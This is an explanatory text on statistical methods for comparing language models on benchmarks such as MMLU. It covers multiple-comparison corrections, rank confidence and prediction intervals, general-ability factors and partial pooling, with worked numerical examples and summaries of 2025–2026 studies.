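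The 7-point figure assumes that the models' errors are independent. When all the models answer the same items, an easy set raises every score without changing which model comes first. If each pair of models disagrees on 20% of the items, the overstatement falls to about 5.5 points.

*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) measured the effect with eight configurations of one small Qwen model on MMLU-Pro. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the top score was on average 3.1 points above the best configuration's true accuracy. When each configuration answered its own eight questions, the top score was 18.9 points too high. Much of the difference comes from the number of questions, since giving each configuration eight times as many cuts the standard error by a factor of 2.8 by itself.

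Published leaderboards have the same problem. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated its size by drawing random sets of tasks from a benchmark, with repeats allowed, and ranking the models again on each set. They then compared the winner's score on each set with its score on the full benchmark. Because the sets were smaller than the benchmark, they scaled the average excess down to match the benchmark's full size.

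Xu and colleagues estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. The two largest corrections were for benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks, they lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

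To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The top score was off by 2.4 points on average before the correction and 0.7 points after it. Evaluators with enough items can also choose the best model on one half and publish its score on the other. A small MMLU subject has 100 items, so this would leave only 50 for each purpose.

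### Holm's correction and the false discovery rate

Evaluators who run many tests can limit false differences by requiring stronger evidence from each one. They usually measure that evidence with a $p$-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equal. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 57 subjects, a difference needs a $p$-value below about 0.0009.

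The statistician Sture Holm published a less strict version in 1979. It sorts the $K$ $p$-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with

$$\frac{0.05}{K-k+1}$$

It stops at the first $p$-value above its threshold and counts only the differences before that point as significant. Like Bonferroni's method, it keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, however the tests depend on each other.

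Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings. The method Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995 compares the $k$-th smallest $p$-value with $0.05\,k/K$. It takes the largest $k$ for which the $p$-value is at or below this threshold, and counts that difference and all those with smaller $p$-values as findings. The table applies both methods to invented results for two models in six subjects.

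| Subject | $p$-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 0.002 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Genetics | 0.009 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Geography | 0.020 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| History | 0.030 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Economics | 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Philosophy | 0.400 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, the differences between the models are statistically significant in five subjects. Under Holm's method, the differences in astronomy and genetics remain significant, and testing stops at geography. Benjamini and Hochberg's method keeps four of the five subjects and drops economics. Bonferroni's single threshold of 0.0083 leaves only astronomy.

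Every correction also misses some real differences. Suppose two models differ in 28 of 57 subjects and are equal in the other 29. Each subject has 173 questions (the MMLU median), and each real gap is 9.5 points, which an uncorrected test detects 80% of the time. If the tests are independent, the average results are roughly as follows:

| Method | Real differences found, of 28 | False differences |
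|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22 | 1.5 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 18 | 0.5 |
| Holm | 9 | 0.03 |

Holm's method misses two thirds of the real differences. That may be acceptable if one false claim would have serious consequences, for instance when a company will use the model in whichever subject it appears to do better. Benjamini and Hochberg's method is better for choosing subjects to test further, since new questions can reveal the occasional false difference.

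The false discovery rate applies to the list as a whole and does not identify the wrong entries. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a study of models that give in to users' mistaken views, reports 166 tests, of which 77 passed the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. About four of those 77 could be false positives. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way, whereas Holm's method works under any dependence.

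Correcting for multiple comparisons also changes conclusions about overall scores. Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after it, with either Bonferroni's or Holm's method. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs among nine older models with published MMLU scores. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant after correction but would have been without it. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because only the overall accuracies were public. Some of these three gaps might have been significant in a paired test.

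The correction should count every comparison the evaluator looked at, even if the report mentions only a few. A law firm that decides before seeing any results to compare two models only in law has one test and needs no correction. If the firm looks through all 57 subjects and then picks out law because the gap is large, it should correct for 57 tests.

### From pairwise tests to a rank confidence interval

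A list of significant pairs is hard to read when there are many models. A rank confidence interval turns it into a range of possible places for each model. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build one for each model in four steps:

1. Test every other model to see whether it is better than this one, and apply Holm's method to these tests at the 2.5% level.
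2. Test every other model to see whether it is worse, and again apply Holm's method at 2.5%.
3. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better.
4. The worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

Suppose models P, Q, R, S and T answer the same questions, and the gap between any two models' scores has a standard error of 2.3 points.

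| Model | Accuracy | Significantly better models | Significantly worse models | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 88% | none | R, S, T | 1 to 2 |
| Q | 85% | none | S, T | 1 to 3 |
| R | 81% | P | T | 2 to 4 |
| S | 79% | P, Q | T | 3 to 4 |
| T | 70% | P, Q, R, S | none | 5 |

For R, the 7-point gap to P has a one-sided $p$-value of 0.001, below Holm's first threshold of 0.025/4 = 0.006. The 4-point gap to Q has a $p$-value of 0.04 and is not significant. One model is therefore significantly better than R and one is significantly worse, so R's true rank could be 2, 3 or 4.

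These intervals have marginal coverage: each one, taken alone, contains the model's true rank at least 95% of the time. With 15 models, the chance that at least one interval is wrong can be much higher than 5%. Someone who picks a model after seeing the ranking needs simultaneous coverage, a 95% chance that all the intervals are right. Neuhof and Benjamini achieve this by applying Holm's method once to the tests in both directions for all pairs, 20 tests in this example. The 6-point gap between Q and S is then no longer significant, so Q's interval widens to ranks 1–4 and S's to ranks 2–4. Simultaneous coverage within each subject does not correct for looking at 57 subjects, which would require a single correction across all the subjects' tests.

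Ordinary rank intervals also assume that evaluators check the results only once, after a preset number of items. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equal models and checked the ranking 200 times as the answers came in. Intervals with a nominal 5% error rate were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test.

Khosravi and Huo's own method lets evaluators check the results any number of times. For each pair of models, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and on every item bets a fixed share of it that one model will outscore the other. If that model is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. A large sum is therefore strong evidence of a real difference, however often evaluators check the results. After combining the bets for all pairs, Khosravi and Huo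 found errors in only 1.6% of the simulated runs.

They also applied the method to the 20 highest-scoring of 395 older models on MMLU. Halfway through the benchmark, they could confirm the order of half of the 190 pairs of models, and by the end they could confirm 99%. The 99% applies only to accuracy on MMLU's own questions, so more than 1% of the pairs could change order on new ones.

### Fifteen models, 57 subjects and 100 prompts

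Neuhof and Benjamini used rank intervals to find the sources of uncertainty in an MMLU ranking. Their data come from PromptEval, a project that tested 15 models on each MMLU question with 100 different prompt wordings. The researchers drew 100 questions at random from each of the 57 subjects, which gives 570,000 responses per model. The models date from about 2024, so the ranking itself is out of date.

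For each pair of models they calculated the average difference $\bar d$ over $n$ units, the standard deviation $s$ of the differences between units, and the usual test statistic:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

They repeated this with three definitions of a unit. The average difference is the same in all three, but the uncertainty is not.

| Unit | Number of units | Rank intervals |
|---|---|---|
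| One response | 570,000 | Each model has a single possible rank |
| One subject, averaged over questions and prompts | 57 | Several overlap, and three models could be fourth |
| One prompt wording, averaged over subjects and questions | 100 | Similar to those for single responses |

The 100 responses to one question are not independent. Treating each response as a separate unit therefore makes the ranking look completely settled, with a standard error much too small for any claim about new questions or subjects.

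The ranking looks settled again when prompts are the units of analysis, so prompt wording has little effect on the order of the models by their average across all subjects. Having more prompts than subjects could explain the narrower intervals, so Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the analysis with 57 randomly chosen prompts and got consistent results. They conclude that the gaps between models vary more across subjects than across prompts.

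Some of that variation between subjects probably comes from differences between questions. Each subject average uses only 100 questions, so the averages would differ somewhat even if every subject had the same true gap. Analyzing the 5,700 questions as individual units would help separate subject effects from question effects, but the paper does this only within single subjects, where questions also mattered more than prompts.

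Rank intervals for single subjects vary a lot in width. In clinical knowledge the models form several distinct groups, while in virology almost all of them could be tied. Some of MMLU's virology questions also have faulty answers. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) analyses the same 15 models and finds that high school macroeconomics separates several groups of models, but in abstract algebra the intervals overlap almost completely and no model can be distinguished from another.

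The models may still differ in how good they are at abstract algebra. With 100 questions, one answer per question and 20% disagreement, a real gap between two of the 15 models would have to be about 17 points to have an 80% chance of meeting Holm's first threshold. Averaging over 100 prompts lowers that figure somewhat, but a gap of several points could still go undetected. MMLU also has almost four times as many questions on high school macroeconomics (390), which may explain part of the contrast.

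Neuhof and Benjamini also tried removing subjects that do not separate the models. They called a subject non-informative if at least 14 of the 15 models could rank in the top three, which was true of 27 of the 57 subjects. Using the same data to choose subjects and rank models can produce false findings, so they split the 5% error rate into 1.5% for choosing subjects and 3.5% for ranking models.

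A ranking based on the other 30 subjects is easier to interpret, but it can make the differences between these models look larger than they are across all of MMLU, because it leaves out the 27 subjects in which the models are hardest to distinguish. With more questions, some of those 27 subjects might also have shown differences between the models.

### Predicting a model's rank in a new subject

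Neuhof and Benjamini calculate a rank prediction interval, a range meant to contain a model's true rank in a subject that the benchmark does not cover. A confidence interval for the model's overall rank does not provide this range, because it describes average performance. The confidence interval narrows as evaluators add data, but the prediction interval will not necessarily narrow, because a model's rank may really differ between subjects.

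The method starts with a confidence interval for the model's rank in each of $N$ subjects. It sorts the $N$ best possible ranks from smallest to largest, then sorts the $N$ worst possible ranks the same way. If $a$ is the allowed error from differences between subjects, the prediction interval runs from the best possible rank at position $(N+1)\,a/2$, rounded down, to the worst possible rank at position $(N+1)(1-a/2)$, rounded up.

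To test this on MMLU, Neuhof and Benjamini set $a$ at 0.5, built the intervals from 47 randomly chosen subjects and kept the other ten for checking. The interval then runs from the 12th smallest best possible rank to the 36th smallest worst possible rank. If the new subject comes from the same population as the other 47, its best possible rank is equally likely to fall at any of the 48 positions in the combined order. It therefore has at most a 12 in 48, or 25%, chance of lying below the interval. The same argument gives at most 25% at the other end. The new subject's own confidence interval also has a 5% chance of missing the true rank, which leaves a guaranteed coverage of

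$$1-0.25-0.25-0.05=45\%$$

A range guaranteed to be right only 45% of the time is a weak basis for choosing a model. The real coverage is usually higher, because the confidence intervals within subjects tend to be wider than necessary. In simulations with 200 observations per subject and the same $a$, the prediction intervals contained the true rank about 70% to 83% of the time on average. A stronger guarantee requires a wider interval. With 47 subjects and the same 5% error within subjects, the method can guarantee at most about 91%, and the interval then runs from the model's best possible rank in any subject to its worst possible rank in any subject. For most of the 15 models, that would probably cover a large part of the ranking.

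On the ten unseen MMLU subjects, average coverage was at least 45% for every model. This is a mild test. With only ten subjects, the estimate has a standard error of about 16 points. The true ranks are unknown, so Neuhof and Benjamini could check only whether each subject's confidence interval fell inside the prediction interval. The ten subjects were also chosen at random from MMLU's own list, so they resemble the other 47.

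The method assumes that the old and new subjects are independent draws from the same population. MMLU's subjects are not a random sample of human knowledge, and some are closely related, such as the four mathematics subjects. The intervals may therefore work for another academic subject with multiple-choice questions but fail for Brazilian tax law or software repair. Holding out a whole field, such as mathematics, would be a harder test of the assumption.

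Two models can also have the same prediction interval for different reasons. On TabArena, a leaderboard of methods for making predictions from tables of data, Neuhof and Benjamini found two methods with identical prediction intervals. One had an uncertain rank on most datasets, while the other had a precise rank on some datasets and an uncertain rank on others. Someone choosing between them should look at the intervals for datasets like their own.

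### Subjects as a sample or as a fixed list

Whether to count subjects as units depends on the claim. Statisticians call a factor random if a conclusion should extend to values that were not tested, and fixed if the conclusion concerns only the values in the study. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) applies this distinction to experiments that compare language models. If the claim is that one model is better at academic subjects in general, MMLU's 57 subjects are a sample, and subject is a random factor. For a school choosing a model for the ten subjects it teaches, subject is a fixed factor.

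Suppose two models answer $n$ different questions in each of $K$ subjects. Let $V_S$ be the variance of the true gap between subjects, and $V_Q$ the variance of the difference between questions in the same subject. If the subjects are a sample, the standard error of the average gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_S}{K}+\frac{V_Q}{Kn}}$$

If the subjects are a fixed list rather than a sample, variation in the gap between subjects no longer adds to the standard error of the overall gap between two models. Suppose a benchmark has 57 subjects with 100 questions each, the true gap varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the models disagree on about 20% of the questions. The standard error is 0.9 points if the subjects are a sample and 0.6 if they are fixed. An overall lead of 1.5 points would then be significant for these 57 subjects but not for academic subjects in general.

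Adding questions to the same subjects shrinks only the second term. With unlimited questions in each of the 57 subjects, the standard error for the sample would fall from 0.9 to 0.7 points. Spreading the original 5,700 questions over 114 subjects instead would reduce it almost as much, to 0.75.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar pattern in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They estimated how reliably a test would rank models across varied tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same total number of tasks, reliability was about 0.44 when the tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 when they were spread over nine. For a claim about one benchmark or one fixed list of subjects, the extra variety would not help, and it would be better to add more questions on that list. A prediction interval would not help either,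 because the test already includes the subjects on the list.

### Differences too small to matter

With 570,000 responses per model, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore added an indifference margin, the largest difference that a user would consider unimportant. They then test whether one model leads by more than this margin, rather than by more than zero.

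With a two-point margin, the rank intervals overlapped for all three kinds of unit, including single responses. The settled ranking of the 15 models therefore depended partly on gaps too small or too uncertain to count as leads of more than two points. In the five-model example, the same margin widens P's interval from ranks 1–2 to ranks 1–3, because the data no longer show that P leads R by more than the margin.

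The right margin depends on how the model will be used. A two-point difference in accuracy may matter little to someone who checks every answer, but for a company that processes a million questions a month, it means 20,000 more wrong answers each month. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend setting the margin in advance or using separate data to choose it. Otherwise, an evaluator could pick whichever margin keeps a favoured model in first place.

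If a test fails to show that one model leads another by more than two points, the two may still be more than two points apart. Showing that they are within two points requires the whole confidence interval for the gap to lie between −2 and +2. If the models disagree on 20% of the questions, a 95% interval that narrow takes about 1,900 shared questions, even when the observed gap is zero. No MMLU subject has that many, so with one answer per question and that much disagreement, a tie in a single subject usually means only that the test could not separate the models.

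## How far one general ability explains subject scores

An overall score is most useful when models that do well in one subject, such as law, usually do well in others, such as physics. The overall score then predicts a model's results even in subjects with few questions. Evaluators can also use the model's results in other subjects to improve an estimate based on only 19 or 100 questions.

Across large collections of models, those that score higher in one subject tend to score higher in others. This pattern is much weaker among models of similar strength, which are usually the ones people choose between.

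### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 15 benchmarks, which it sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. It measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* gives a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's longer write-up has the same figures in its summary but swaps them in a later sentence.)

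If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.79 means that two benchmarks rank about 20% of model pairs in opposite orders, and 0.68 means about 25%. A mathematics test therefore predicts a coding ranking almost as well as another coding test would, although even two tests in the same category rank about one pair in five differently. The data are limited, since some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common.

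Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a similar pattern with 53 models and 48 benchmarks. Model rankings on knowledge tests often matched those on reasoning tests as closely as rankings on two reasoning tests matched each other. The researchers also predicted held-back answers on pairs of benchmarks, giving each model either one ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a random correct answer had a higher predicted probability than a random wrong one. For a knowledge test paired with a reasoning test, using separate abilities raised the AUC by only 0.011. Safety benchmarks were less consistent, and tests of refusal or bias often disagreed with other tests of the same thing.

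Some of the agreement between subject scores may come from answer format. Desai and colleagues found that, among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. All MMLU subjects use the same four-option format, so a model that handles the format badly loses points in every subject. This raises the correlations between subjects even if a model's knowledge of one subject does little to predict its knowledge of another.

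### The general ability factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence to explain this pattern. The general ability factor applies this idea to AI models. It is a single number, estimated for each model, that accounts for the tendency of subject scores to rise and fall together.

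Principal component analysis is a common way to estimate it. Each benchmark's scores first go onto a common scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $z_b$ is a model's score on benchmark $b$, its general factor is a weighted sum over the $K$ benchmarks:

$$G=v_1z_1+v_2z_2+\dots+v_Kz_K$$

The squares of the weights add up to 1, and a computer chooses the weights that make $G$ vary as much as possible between models. The result is the first principal component. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation $r$, it would explain this share of the total variance:

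$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With 15 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73, which is Epoch AI's median over all pairs, the share would be about 75%.

Published estimates of how much of the variance in scores one general factor explains range from about half to 90%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with 40% to 60% in typical studies of people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks and found 75%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that found 65.6%. The lowest estimate, about half, is from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers more varied tests, including computer use and video.

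Even a share of 90% leaves room for subject differences that matter. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of $d$ points across models and the general factor explains a share $R$ of their variance, the typical error in predicting a score from the factor is

$$d\sqrt{1-R}$$

If scores in a subject have a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error in predicting them from general ability is 3.2 points when that ability explains 90% of the variance, 5 points when it explains 75% and 7.1 points when it explains 50%. The best models' scores often differ by less than these errors.

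After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a weaker second component that was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at computer tasks and badly at video questions and the hardest mathematics. The top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves a model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Correlations between scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks and its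 models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Only in the deep world would a high overall score be a good guide to subjects that developers have neglected.

### Why a wide range of models raises correlations

A correlation depends on which models are in the comparison. Suppose a model's true accuracy in each subject is its general level plus a separate deviation for that subject, and the deviations have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the general levels have variance $V_G$ and the deviations variance $V_D$, the correlation between two subjects is

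$$\frac{V_G}{V_G+V_D}$$

The deviations are the same size in every row of this table. Only the spread of general levels changes.

| Models compared | Standard deviation of general levels | Correlation between two subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and strong models from several years | 15 points | 0.96 |
| Models from one year | 5 points | 0.74 |
| Close rivals | 1.5 points | 0.20 |

The correlation of 0.96 comes mostly from comparisons between models with very different general levels. Two models 30 points apart will almost never change order in a subject. If they are one point apart, the generally weaker model will be truly better in a given subject about 41% of the time. A leaderboard can therefore show a correlation above 0.9 and still be little help in choosing between its top two models for legal work.

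Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those on other benchmarks.

Krakauer tried to reduce the problem by dividing the models into four periods and repeating the analysis with four benchmarks.

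| Period | Models | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor weakened when developers began releasing specialised reasoning models. That may be right, but the last period has only four models. With four models and four tests, random scores would produce a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average, so the observed 64% is very weak evidence about the general factor. Krakauer acknowledges that the samples are too small for firm conclusions.

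### Train-before-Test

Models may also rank differently on two tests because their developers prepared them differently. For example, one model may have seen thousands of medical exam questions during training and another none. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) gave every model the same preparation to see whether the rankings would then agree, in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*.

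They used 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks, each with at least 1,000 training examples. Before testing a model on a benchmark, they fine-tuned it (trained it further) with five passes through that benchmark's training questions. They tried three settings for the size of the training steps and kept the version that scored best on separate validation questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

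They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order on two benchmarks minus the share in the opposite order. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.52 means 24% of pairs change order, and a tau of 0.76 means 12% do.

| Measure | Models as released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Tau between the two mathematics tests | 0.55 | 0.84 |
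| Average tau between Natural Questions Open and the other tests | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variance explained by the first component | 70% | 86% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Among the Qwen models alone, the first component explained 93% of the variance after fine-tuning.

Another result counts against the explanation that fine-tuning simply makes the models more alike. The researchers also measured how well each model predicted new text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and scientific papers, all written after the models' release. Base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, ranked similarly on this measure before fine-tuning and on the benchmarks afterwards (a tau of 0.78). The fine-tuned rankings therefore seem to reflect something the base models already had. The agreement was much weaker for instruction-tuned models (a tau of 0.51).

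The results suggest that many rank reversals come from uneven preparation, which can include familiarity with a test's format as well as knowledge of its subject. However, Zhang and colleagues intend the method to measure a model's potential, and they still recommend directly testing models that people will use as released. A law firm that uses a model through a website gets the model as the developer prepared it, including any gaps in its preparation for law. The ranking after fine-tuning is more relevant to a company that plans to train a model on its own documents.

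The evidence on subjects is also limited. Most of the 24 benchmarks test language understanding, common sense or general question answering, and none is about law. The models vary 200-fold in size, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so many pairs are easy to rank. None is close to today's best, and some commercial developers do not easily let outsiders fine-tune their models.

### Partial pooling

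If a model's other results predict its physics score, evaluators can use them to correct a noisy physics result. Partial pooling combines the raw score with the prediction and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable:

$$\text{estimate}=w\times\text{raw score}+(1-w)\times\text{prediction}$$

$$w=\frac{s^2}{s^2+SE^2}$$

$SE$ is the standard error of the raw score. The between-subject spread $s$ is the typical distance between a model's true accuracy in a subject and the prediction from its other subjects. If the test is large, $SE$ is small and the raw score gets most of the weight. If true accuracy is usually close to the prediction, $s$ is small and the prediction gets most of the weight.

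Model A, from the example with law, biology and physics, scored 60% on 100 physics items. Suppose its scores in other subjects predict 75%, and the spread is 5 points. The squared standard error is $60\times40/100=24$, so $w=25/(25+24)=0.51$. The estimate is $0.51\times60+0.49\times75$, or about 67%. The table shows how this changes with the number of items.

| Items | Standard error of raw score | Weight on raw score | Pooled estimate | Standard error of pooled estimate |
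|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 11.2 points | 17% | 72.5% | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 51% | 67.3% | 3.5 points |
| 173 | 3.7 points | 64% | 65.4% | 3.0 points |
| 1,534 | 1.3 points | 94% | 60.9% | 1.2 points |

With 19 items, the size of GPQA Diamond's biology section, the estimate of about 72% depends mostly on the prediction. Pooling hardly changes the estimate for a section with 1,534 items, the size of MMLU's professional law section.

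Pooling also shrinks the gaps between models. Model B scored 78% on the same physics items. If its predicted score is also 75%, its pooled estimate is about 77%, and its lead over Model A falls from 18 points to about nine. This guards against false differences, because extreme scores in subjects with few items are often partly luck.

The drawback of pooling is that it makes true specialists look less specialized. Suppose Model A's true physics score is 60%. Over many repeated tests with 100 items, its raw scores would average 60%, but its pooled estimates would average about 67% and understate its weakness by half. Pooling also understates strengths. A physics specialist with a raw score of 90% and a prediction of 75% gets an estimate of 86% with 100 items and only 80% with 19.

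Pooling lowers the average squared error only for models whose true accuracy is within a certain distance of the prediction. That distance is

$$\sqrt{2s^2+SE^2}$$

For 100 items, with $s=5$ and $SE=4.9$, pooling makes an estimate less accurate on average when the model's true subject score differs from the prediction by more than 8.6 points. If these differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, about one in 12 is that large. Pooling therefore improves most estimates but worsens those for models with unusual strengths and weaknesses, which a subject breakdown should reveal.

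The estimate also depends on the spread. With a spread of 2 points, Model A's physics estimate would be 73%, and with 10 points it would be 63%. Evaluators can estimate the spread from many models and subjects, but a value that suits general-purpose models may be far too small for a model built for physics. If evaluators publish the raw score and the number of items next to the pooled estimate, readers can see how much the adjustment changed the score.

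Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity avoid this pull because each uses only a model's results in that field. But they are noisy, since a model can get a field score from as few as two benchmarks.

### An item response model for 56 MMLU subjects

Xie and colleagues developed a version of partial pooling that works from individual answers. They give each model a separate ability in every subject and estimate how informative each question is. The probability that model $i$ correctly answers question $j$ in subject $t$ is

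$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(a_{tj}\,\theta_{it}+d_{tj})$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve used in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The model's ability in the subject is $\theta_{it}$, scaled so that the average over all models is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The easiness of the question is $d_{tj}$, and its discrimination $a_{tj}$ sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

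If a question has an easiness of 0 and a discrimination of 1, an average model has a 50% chance of getting it right and a model one standard deviation above average has a 73% chance. With a discrimination of 0.2, the stronger model's chance is only 55%, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of ability. With a discrimination of 0, the answer has no effect on the estimated ability.

To share information between subjects, Xie and colleagues add a general ability $\theta_G$ for each model and choose all the values together to minimise

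$$\sum_t \frac{L_t}{J_t}+\lambda\sum_t \sin(\theta_t,\theta_G)$$

$L_t$ measures how badly the formula fits the answers in subject $t$. $J_t$ is the number of questions in the subject, included so that large subjects do not dominate. The sine term penalizes subjects whose abilities differ from general ability. It equals $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation across models between ability in the subject and general ability, so it is 0 if the two are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are uncorrelated.

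$\lambda$ controls how strongly the penalty ties the subjects together. When it is zero, each subject is fitted separately. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, each model's abilities in the different subjects converge to a single value, which is complete pooling. Xie and colleagues chose a value of about 157 by cross-validation, repeatedly hiding part of the data and checking which value of $\lambda$ best predicted it.

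They first tested the method on simulated data with 100 models and 18 subjects of 50 to 100 questions, where they knew the true abilities. The method estimated subject abilities much more accurately than fitting each subject separately, at every level of difference between subjects they tried. Complete pooling was about as accurate as the method when the subjects were very similar, but less accurate when they were not.

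They then applied it to the answers of 4,272 models on 56 MMLU subjects. The raw subject scores were strongly correlated, with a median correlation of 0.916 and a range of 0.489 to 0.991. The table shows how closely the fitted abilities in eight subjects follow the general ability.

| Subject | Sine | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Professional psychology | 0.000 | 1.000 |
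| Professional law | 0.080 | 0.993 |
| College physics | 0.321 | 0.928 |
| High school mathematics | 0.380 | 0.886 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.535 | 0.847 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.562 | 0.901 |
| Global facts | 0.572 | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | 0.749 | 0.442 |

The near-perfect matches are partly due to the sine penalty. Near zero, it grows in proportion to the departure from the general ability, and such penalties tend to set small departures to exactly zero. The fit therefore does not show that professional psychology measures nothing beyond the general ability. The raw correlations are better evidence for a strong general factor because the penalty does not affect them.

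College mathematics is the clearest exception, with a rank correlation of 0.44 with general ability. If abilities follow a bell curve, this means about 35% of model pairs rank differently in college mathematics than in general ability. High school mathematics and physics also depart from general ability, and in a similar direction, which suggests a separate quantitative ability.

Chance may explain some of the college mathematics result, because the subject has only about 100 questions and they were very hard for these models. If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points around 35% and matched general ability perfectly, the raw scores would still correlate with it at only about 0.72. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) also found that questions in college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics separated models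 less well than those in any other MMLU subject. But chance is probably not the whole explanation, because abstract algebra has about as few questions and is about as hard, yet its rank correlation is 0.85.

### What complete pooling does to the ranking

Xie and colleagues tested whether the subject differences matter for an overall ranking by ranking the models again under complete pooling. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.938 with their original one, but 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places, and their median rank went from 234 to 1,399.

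These models did especially well in subjects such as moral scenarios, professional law and elementary mathematics. When a single ranking of models must cover all subjects, many questions that fit the ranking in their own subject no longer fit the overall one. The share of questions with an estimated discrimination of zero rose from 19.6% to 30.0%, so models lost credit for correct answers to the questions that fell to zero. Two rankings can therefore correlate strongly even when some models move very far between them.

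A plain average of the subject accuracies, which weights every subject equally, gave much the same top models overall as Xie and colleagues' more complicated method. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.958 and shared 19 of their top 20 models. Complete pooling was further from Xie and colleagues' ranking, placing Qwen2-72B 734th when their method placed it 17th and the plain average placed it 13th.

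The 4,272 models are much less varied than one might expect from their number. The data come from an archived version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. About 98% of the models are community variants that users made by fine-tuning or merging a small number of base models, and half of those with a recorded size have about 7 billion parameters. The 271 models that fell may therefore include many near-copies that all fell for the same reason.

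The top of the ranking is especially doubtful because 17 of the top 20 models belong to one series of fine-tuned models, and leaderboard users had questioned the series' unusually high scores. If those models were trained on MMLU questions, their subject scores would reflect which questions were in the training data rather than knowledge of each subject. The results are good evidence that one factor dominated among older open models, but they do not show how well it describes the leading models of late 2026.

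### HiBayES and small samples

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published general software for partial pooling (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025, *HiBayES*). It is designed for evaluations with very little data, including those with fewer than 20 results. Such evaluations are becoming more common because running a single AI agent task can cost hundreds of dollars.

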